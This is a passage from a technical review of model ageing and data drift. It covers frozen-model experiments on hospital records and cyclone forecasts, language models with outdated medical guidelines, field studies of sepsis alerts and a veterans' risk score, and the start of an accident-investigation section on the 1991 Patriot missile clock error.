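| 2012 | 90 | 84 | 75 |
| 2015 | 89 | 88 | 80 |
| 2018 | 88 | 87 | 85 |

Each row follows one frozen model, and each column compares models of different ages on the same patients. The 2012 model falls from 90% to 75% by 2018. In the 2018 column, a fully up-to-date model gets 85%, so newer training recovers 10 of the 15 points that the 2012 model lost. The remaining 5-point drop suggests that the 2018 patients were harder to predict. The 10 points may overstate the effect of age, because newer models in this design also have more training data.

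Holzinger and Colletti summarize a matrix by its decay, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the entries for later, unseen periods. For this matrix, the decay is (90 + 88 + 85)/3 − (84 + 75 + 80)/3 = 8 points. This average combines short and long gaps, so it understates the decline of a model that nobody updates for six years.

### Ageing across four industries

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model, from a linear model to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs. The tasks were not safety-critical, and the datasets covered waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel.

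In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, a model was trained on one year of data and then made predictions for a randomly chosen later date. The researchers divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so 1 meant no change and 2 meant the squared error had doubled. They found degradation in 91% of the pairs.

That percentage counts the pairs that got worse but doesn't show how much worse they got. Some models declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. A third group remained fairly accurate on average, but their errors became more variable. An operator who tracks only the average would miss this change. On one dataset, a neural network became inaccurate after a good first year, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

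Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, and they conclude that model ageing is separate from drift in the data. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a frozen model's error rate can change only by chance or because the data change. But the experiment shows that changes in the data can be too subtle to see in a graph of the outcome, and that some models are much more sensitive to them than others. An operator who waits for the data to look different before checking the model may therefore wait too long.

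### Intensive care and a new record system

Two other experiments tested models on safety-critical tasks, such as predicting which intensive care patients would die or develop sepsis. Both used past records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so the models did not affect anyone's care.

In 2008 the hospital switched records programs, from CareVue to MetaVision. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) covers 21,877 intensive care stays from before and after the switch. Its models used 181 vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care. MetaVision stored every measurement under a new code. The code for heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045. A model that used the old code received no heart rates after the switch, although nurses were still measuring them.

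The public version of these records hides the true dates, so earlier researchers had trained and tested their models on a mixture of years. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years and compared this approach with training on past years and testing on later ones. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.82 on mixed years but averaged 0.76 on later years.

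The random forest's AUROC fell by 0.29 between the first test year and the worst later one, even though the researchers retrained it every year on all earlier records instead of freezing it. It presumably failed because records from before the switch contained none of the new codes. Most of the other models also recovered slowly, even once the training data included some MetaVision records.

Matching the codes worked much better. The researchers used expert knowledge to sort the 181 measurements into 68 clinical groups, so that both codes for heart rate fed the same input. The random forest's largest drop shrank from 0.29 to 0.06. The other three types of model lost between 0.01 and 0.13 with the groups, compared with between 0.13 and 0.22 without them. An automatic method that grouped measurements by their written descriptions helped some models but not the random forest.

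Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied the same hospital without such a switch, using only MetaVision records from 2008 to 2019. Four hours after a patient arrived in intensive care, their neural networks predicted death within a week, sepsis within a week, the need for a ventilator within a day, and a stay of more than three further days.

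Models trained on data from 2008–2010 and then frozen declined most at predicting sepsis, where AUROC fell by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Even this decline, over about nine years of ordinary change, was smaller than the decline in predicting deaths after the switch to the new record system. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and partly different tasks.

To show what the loss would mean on a ward, Guo and colleagues calculated the errors that would occur among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

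| Sepsis model trained on | Tested on | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with a robustness method | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The frozen model eventually missed one more patient with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms. It had already missed 4 of 11 cases when it was new, so most of its later misses had little to do with its age. The table also shows why both kinds of error matter, since the model trained on 2017–2019 data missed slightly more cases than the one trained on 2008–2016 data but raised fewer false alarms.

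The table shows one of several robustness methods that the team tried. Some looked for patterns that held in every period of the training data. Others also used up to 1,500 recent patients' records without their outcomes. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that it is hard to protect a model without knowing what kind of shift to expect. This fits Garg and colleagues' proof that one cannot, in general, tell from inputs alone how accurate a model still is.

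### Do the most accurate models age fastest?

In July 2026 Holzinger and Colletti reported that models with better test scores often lose more accuracy over time, yet a hospital choosing between two models would normally buy the one with the better score. The study's three tasks only stand in for safety-critical ones: classifying school portraits as male or female, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and sorting scientific papers by subject.

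The portraits show American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which recognize patterns in small areas of an image, were right about 92.8% of the time on portraits from the period covered by their training data. On later portraits their accuracy dropped by almost 14 points, to about 79%. A small, simpler network whose design does not take into account which pixels are neighbours started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points.

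Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features the models used. The convolutional networks relied on small details, such as those around the eyes, that separated the sexes well in the training years. These details became less informative as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed. The simpler network used the whole picture, which made it less accurate but less dependent on the period its training pictures came from.

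But the simpler network had less accuracy to lose, since guessing would be right about half the time. The convolutional network lost 13.9 of its 42.8 points above 50%, or 32%, while the simpler network lost 7.1 of 19.3, or 37%. The convolutional network was still far more accurate on later portraits on average, although its lead disappeared for the most distant years. A buyer would be wrong to choose the weaker model just because it declines more slowly, unless nobody was going to update it for a very long time.

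The Amazon reviews gave a similar result. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, fitted the training years closely, but their error grew by up to 0.128 on later reviews. Networks that ignored word order started with a larger error, but it grew by less than 0.09. The pattern did not hold for scientific papers, where the networks trained for the task were about equally accurate and lost accuracy at about the same rate. Holzinger and Colletti note that their models differed in size as well as design, so they could not fully separate the effects of the two.

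Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in language models. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, they tested models on news, encyclopedia articles and questions about future events. More capable models generally performed better at first but declined faster after their release.

### Language models and changed medical advice

Medical questions are closer to safety-critical use, although no patient or doctor acted on the answers in these tests. New research can change which answer to a question is accepted as correct, which is a form of concept drift.

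*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) presents two sets of questions built from Cochrane reviews, which pool the best available studies on a medical question. The larger set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. The smaller, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 whose verdict changed when researchers updated the review. One of the 512 is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Reviewers called for better studies in 2011, and in 2019 reviewers concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

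Eight language models judged, without looking anything up, whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On MedChangeQA, between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because random guessing among three answers would also match the old verdict about 33% of the time. Six models agreed more with the old verdicts than with the new ones, most by a small margin, and two agreed more with the new ones.

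Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 questions about treatment guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and the other two wrong answers a combined 3% of the time. If its errors had been random guesses, it would have chosen those two about twice as often as the outdated one.

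Guan and colleagues found that language-model accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when the training data end. They suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because people have had longer to cite them. Vladika and colleagues found that older reviews generally appeared more often than recent ones in the training data of one open model. A language model can therefore be behind on recent medicine when a hospital first installs it.

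Letting the model search for current guidelines did not reliably improve its accuracy. One search system raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by about 3. In one failed case, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, which may have caused the error.

Changes in the law are easier to date. Until January 2025, for example, tenants in Germany could object to a termination notice only in writing, but now an email is enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked language models about amendments like this one that took effect after the models' training data ended. The models did very badly when they had to answer from memory.

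### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Cyclone forecasting is safety-critical because authorities use it to decide on evacuations. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on data with only weaker cyclones could predict the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

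The researchers trained two versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so for one version the researchers removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This eliminated roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For the control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starts and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

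The full and control versions predicted the strongest storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated them. The restricted version, which had no strong storms in its training data, failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the pressure forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hectopascals, the level that Sun and colleagues used for Category 5. The restricted version's forecasts stayed above 980, equivalent to a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days. When a forecast began with an already very strong storm, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

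All three versions had about equally good scores on the usual accuracy measures for ordinary weather and weaker cyclones. The restricted version also predicted the paths of the strong storms about as well as the full one. An operator who checked the restricted version in a normal season would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers changed the training data instead of waiting for the world to change, so this was not a test of ageing. But it identifies the cause more clearly than most frozen-model tests do, because all versions had the same design and predicted the same storms, and the control version rules out a simple shortage of data. Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. These versions could predict some intense storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar ones elsewhere. A model's ability to predict an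 event may therefore depend on whether its training data included anything physically similar, wherever it happened.

Newer weather models are much better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared one called FGN with a leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. FGN predicted cyclone positions better for about 90% of the storms, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained partly on a dedicated database of cyclones. It has run live since June 2025 and predicts storm strength better than a specialized regional model. Neither result shows how these models would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data, because nobody removed the strong storms before training.

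### From ageing to neglect

Frozen-model tests isolate ageing well because the model stays the same while the data change. They reveal much less about technical debt because they rarely compare a neglected system with a well-maintained one. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the gap between the old model and the one trained on patients from 2017–2019 is an estimate of what ideal retraining could recover, not of what any hospital lost through neglect. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital could not have trained a model on those patients before treating them.

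The tests also leave out the people who use the system. An increase from 25 false alarms to 32 might make no difference to a nurse, or it might lead the nurse to start ignoring correct alarms. The tests cannot show harm either, because nobody used these models to treat the patients in the records.

The change of record system comes closest to a test of technical debt, because a hospital plans such a change in advance and could identify matching the old codes to the new ones as a specific task. Nestor and colleagues compared models with and without the matched codes across the same change. The random forest's AUROC fell by up to 0.29 without matching and up to 0.06 with it, so leaving the codes unmatched accounts for up to about 0.23 of the drop. Retraining every year did not make up for the unmatched codes, which suggests that doing the right maintenance task matters more than doing maintenance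 regularly.

This estimate is limited because the researchers built their groups in hindsight, using records from both programs. The groups also combined different ways of measuring the same thing, such as several blood sugar tests, so the benefit may not come only from matching old codes to new ones. The experiment covers one switch at one hospital. An intensive care unit would probably notice within days that its model was no longer receiving any heart rates, so the 0.23 measures how large the error could become if left uncorrected.

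## Observation: medical prediction models in hospital use

Tests on stored records can show how quickly a frozen model's performance declines, but a model in a working hospital also depends on a live data feed and on staff who may act on its output. Studies of models in use capture more of these influences, but they have less control because patients, data and treatment can all change at the same time. Some of these studies ran the model without showing staff its output, or recalculated its scores afterwards, so they fall between an experiment and an observation of everyday care.

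### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The alerts came from the original version of Epic's model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100. The researcher Karandeep Singh explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital sent an alert at a score of 6.

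Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected sepsis model scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, to find out whether the nurses' complaints matched the number of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, they aligned the hospitals' data by the week of their first COVID-19 case, applied the threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

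| All 24 hospitals | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients triggering alerts rose from 9% to 21%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and those patients tend to be less ill. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase required 410 additional alerts a day. By the fifth week after the first case, the daily total had reached 1,504.

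Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so the count cannot establish that the model deteriorated, although researchers have since cited the episode as an example of deterioration. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have identified patients who were in danger. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against a virus.

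A changed world fits this case best among the possible causes of failure, since there is no record of a postponed task that would have prepared the model for the new disease. The hospital needed a way to judge the alerts quickly and turn them off, which Wong and colleagues regard as a responsibility of any health system that uses such models. Michigan did both within about a month.

### A model that was weak before the pandemic

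The Michigan alarm had problems well before COVID-19. A team there tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. In this study, mentioned earlier, the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases and most of its alarms were false. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's age could therefore explain some of the weakness, but its design is a more likely cause. In their 2026 validation of the new version, Wong and colleagues suggest that the original did poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics after they suspect an infection,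 so a prediction that depends on the order adds little.

Epic disputed the Michigan results. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also cause the model, which already misses two thirds of cases, to miss more. The two sides also identified sepsis cases differently. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

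The original model did no better at two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that its alerts did not reach a meaningful sensitivity. Random alerts would have avoided patients without sepsis about as well.

### Version 2 and the unit of analysis

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the original, but its measured performance depends on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a day receives about 96. Per-patient evaluation usually uses only the highest score, while per-prediction evaluation judges each score separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston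 area. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one when judged per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for every correct one when judged per prediction.

The gap arises because the per-patient method is lenient. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. If the alarm goes off on Monday morning and the patient develops sepsis on Tuesday night, Monday's alert is left out of the per-patient results but is a false alarm in the per-prediction results, as it probably would be to the nurse on Monday's shift. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which leave less time for a false alarm.

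Many hospitals let staff mute alerts temporarily. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alert often led to later alerts being muted while the patient was becoming ill. The model itself did not change, so the drop came entirely from the simulated muting.

The gap was smaller at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, which, unlike the Boston hospitals, had tuned the model to their own patients. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 per hospital stay, and between 0.75 and 0.86 per prediction of sepsis within four hours. Staff would still have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in that time. The per-stay figure is reasonable for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but the per-prediction figure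 is more informative for estimating how much work the alarm creates.

These choices matter for detecting drift. If a hospital judged its model per patient at installation and per prediction three years later, it could record a fall from 0.86 to 0.62 even if nothing had changed. Changing the definition of sepsis can have a similar effect. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The 0.09 gap between the highest and lowest is as large as the decline in Guo and colleagues' frozen sepsis model over about nine years.

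Dutta and colleagues used the same method each week and found no drift in almost six months, which is a short period. They also found that, under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore came from predictions made after doctors had begun to investigate, and its results could change if doctors began ordering the test earlier or later.

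### A risk score for veterans

The largest study of drift, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. It concerns the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to estimate which veterans in primary care will enter hospital or die within 90 days. The VA uses the scores to plan care and to check, for example, how many high-risk veterans see a palliative care team.

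The VA trained this version on records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues recalculated every score with the original formula, so the results for the earlier years also come from a fixed model. They compared each veteran's December score with the outcome the following March. They found no significant drift on any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, however, the positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimated that the model wrongly flagged 18,288 more veterans than it would have at the original false positive rate.

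This looks like a model wearing out, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. The score is a percentile, and the VA counts everyone at or above the 90th as high-risk, so the model always flags about 10% of veterans, however healthy they are. Meanwhile, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. With a list of fixed length, the predictive-value formula reduces to:

PPV = sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged

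In the first year, the model caught 48.4% of cases. If it had kept catching the same share, the PPV for the 2020 scores would have been 0.484 × 2.97% / 10% = 14.4%. The table repeats this calculation for each year, using the rates that Kolla and colleagues report.

| Scores from December | Outcome rate | Sensitivity | Actual PPV | PPV if sensitivity had stayed at 48.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
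| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |

The lower outcome rate accounts for about 3.8 points of the 4-point drop in PPV. It also explains nearly all the additional false positives, since veterans who stayed well filled the places on the list that sicker veterans had left. A new model with the same sensitivity would have shown the same decline. To keep the PPV at 18.3%, the VA would have needed a model that caught about 62% of cases.

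Kolla and colleagues give more weight to changes in the inputs, such as fewer clinic visits and more telehealth during the pandemic. But when they retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, the drift was no smaller. The AUROC stayed stable, consistent with the model ranking patients about as well as before, but its risk estimates became less reliable for the patients it ranked highest.

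The pandemic may not be the main reason for the lower outcome rate either. Most of the fall, from 3.89% to 3.13%, already appeared in outcomes measured in March 2020, when COVID-19 was only beginning to affect US hospitals. Kolla and colleagues note that changes in data quality or diagnostic criteria can also alter such a rate.

The remaining maintenance question is more about the list than the model. When fewer veterans are at risk, someone has to decide whether flagging 10% of them still makes sense. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years. Many of those visits may have been worthwhile anyway, because palliative care can help people who live much longer than 90 days. Even so, the veterans the VA counted as high-risk and receiving this care became a somewhat healthier group.

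### Separating the patients from the data pipeline

When a model does worse in use than in testing, the patients may have changed or the hospital may be feeding it different data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate the two, in a study of a University of Michigan model that predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals and causes severe diarrhoea.

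The team had trained the model on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using data from a research warehouse, a processed copy of the hospital's records. New entries take between a day and a week to reach the warehouse, too late for daily predictions, so the team built a second pipeline for live use that delivered the data within eight hours. They ran the model on this pipeline from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing the scores to staff. Afterwards, they extracted the same patients' records from the warehouse and ran the model again on those.

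| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Research warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021 | Research warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021 | Live pipeline | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the patients and their care, and the last two differ only in the pipeline. The newer patients were slightly easier to rank, which raised the AUROC by 0.005, but the live pipeline lowered it by 0.016. The net loss of 0.011 is small enough to be due to chance.

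The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, so lower is better. The passage of time accounted for 0.023 of the 0.026 increase. But the risk estimates were already poor. Fewer than 1% of patients developed the infection, so predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored below 0.01. The model was useful for ranking patients, and the pipeline affected that ranking more than the passage of time did.

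Ötles and colleagues then looked for what had gone wrong. The live pipeline had failed to run on 10 of the 356 days. The two pipelines' scores differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 46 hospital stays, and 41 of these stays included many of the failed days. The pipelines also processed patients' locations differently, although the hospital's record system sent both the same information. Medication history made the biggest difference. In the first half of the study, replacing the live version with the warehouse version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

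This case comes closest to a direct observation of technical debt in a hospital model. The mismatched location codes meet the definition, because an engineer could have identified the work in advance and done it by using the same code in both pipelines. Other differences do not meet it, because maintenance could not make the live data match the final record. Doctors change the dates of a prescription after entering it, and the marker for an abnormal laboratory result can arrive up to a day after the result. The team could only make the model depend less on such entries, for example by using the drugs patients had received instead of those doctors had ordered.

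The 0.016 therefore includes the effects of both technical debt and unavoidable delay, and it comes from a pipeline that a research team was watching closely. The defects also date from the start of live use, so they are little evidence of what years of neglect would do. Neglected data handling can do far more damage, as the unmatched codes in the Boston intensive care records did.

A change of setting can easily be mistaken for either cause. A model for predicting deaths after surgery lost a modest but statistically significant amount of accuracy when it went live, according to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*. But its developers had trained it on inpatients and outpatients, then used it only on inpatients, who are probably harder to separate by risk.

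### Stable rankings, more alerts

Some models perform well for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They left all six models unchanged and tested them on records up to 2021, which gave four years of results at the community hospital and three at the specialist centre.

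None of the six had a significant change in AUROC between years, even during the pandemic. These results come from a simulation on past records, although the team had earlier found that similar models did almost as well in live use. The test was also fairly easy. The researchers judged each model at the end of the hospital stay, when the record was fullest, and had no information on when a patient's delirium or sepsis began. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that develops such models.

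The number of alerts was less stable. At the community hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.963 in 2018 to 0.956 in 2021, and about 17 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis in both years. But the model flagged 119 patients per 1,000 in 2018 and 172 in 2021. Even if it had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. Alerts for the other two conditions also became more frequent there, while all three rates stayed about the same at the specialist centre.

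The increase began before COVID-19. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it reflects the growing number of entries in each patient's record, which could raise the model's scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the specialist centre.

The researchers concluded that the models were as useful as before. They used decision curve analysis, which adds up the benefit of correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, based on the risk at which doctors would act. At the sepsis model's threshold of 2.67%, one correct alert is worth about 36 false ones, so 53 additional alerts per 1,000 patients make little difference to the total. The nurses who have to respond might weigh the extra alerts differently.

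Nobody adjusted the thresholds during the simulation, so those 53 alerts are also a rough estimate of how much an unchanged threshold can add to the workload over three years. The hospital could have detected the increase by counting alerts each year, without knowing which patients had sepsis.

### What use does to the measurements

Once staff act on a model's alerts, the feedback loop described earlier can make correct alerts look false. Suppose an alarm flags 135 of 1,000 patients, including 40 of the 50 who would develop sepsis. If nurses respond in time to prevent half of those 40 cases, the records will show only 30 patients with sepsis, 20 of whom the alarm had flagged. Its PPV will seem to drop from 30% to 15% and its sensitivity from 80% to 67%, although its accuracy has not changed.

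Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The measured AUROC fell further when staff intervened more often and when the treatment worked better. They warn that a hospital could respond by retraining or abandoning a model that was helping its patients. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give an accurate measurement, but could put them at risk once the alerts have become part of normal care.

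The bias can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. A common definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom doctors have ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a test that looks for microbes in blood or another body fluid. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study, but they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed similar to those of earlier years after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

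Running a model silently, as the Michigan infection team and both groups in Boston did, avoids these distortions but, like testing on stored records, leaves the nurses out of the study. Alert counts from live systems are more trustworthy as a measure of workload, because treatment does not undo an alert that has already gone off, but they do not show how long each alert took to handle.

Harm to patients is even harder to infer. According to Wong and colleagues' study of alert numbers at 24 hospitals, nobody had shown by 2021 that early warning systems for sepsis reliably improved patients' outcomes. If an alarm was not helping patients, a loss of accuracy may not hurt them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved mathematically that a model can also do harm while its accuracy holds steady or improves.

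The paper's main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

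Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and that with treatment 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. The model's AUROC is then 0.60. If patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival drops to 20%, the AUROC rises to 0.71, because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, while 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were dying within six months.

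## Accident investigations: four systems that met unplanned conditions

Hospital studies can count a model's errors, but they rarely establish how many patients those errors harmed. Accident investigators instead start from a death, an injury or a wreck and trace it back through the people and software involved, often with access to recorded data and internal documents. Their reports are the most detailed evidence of how design assumptions fail, but they cover only systems that failed badly.

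Two of the four systems were automated cars. The other two, the Patriot air defence system and the Ariane 5 rocket, used no machine learning. This section includes them because investigators fully documented the causes of their failures, down to individual calculations in the code, and because an old assumption in working software can cause trouble whether programmers wrote it by hand or trained it on data.

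### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and the Patriot batteries did not fire at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the system calculated time.

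The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They also expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 mph, and the army generally kept its batteries in permanent positions. The battery protecting the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

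The Patriot's computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer could store only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error therefore grew with running time:

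clock error = running time / 2²⁰

After 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, the error was 28,800 / 1,048,576 = 0.027 seconds. After 100 hours it was 360,000 / 1,048,576 = 0.343 seconds. At 3,750 mph, or about 1,676 metres a second, a Scud would travel about 575 metres in 0.343 seconds. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, or nearly 4,500 mph. GAO does not explain the difference.

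The choice of speed does not affect the conclusion. After detecting a missile, the radar searched for it again only within a limited area, called the range gate. Data from Israeli batteries had shown that the gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours, and project officials said the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for 100 hours, by which time the shift would have reached 250%.

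Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel in the subtraction. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time when they adapted the software, which was about 20 years old, to track fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places needed the new conversion, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.343 seconds.

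On this account, an incomplete repair made an old and nearly harmless flaw dangerous. This case is an example, from ordinary software, of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues describe in machine learning systems.

The army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detail. They also never used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although this would have taken only one multiplication. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

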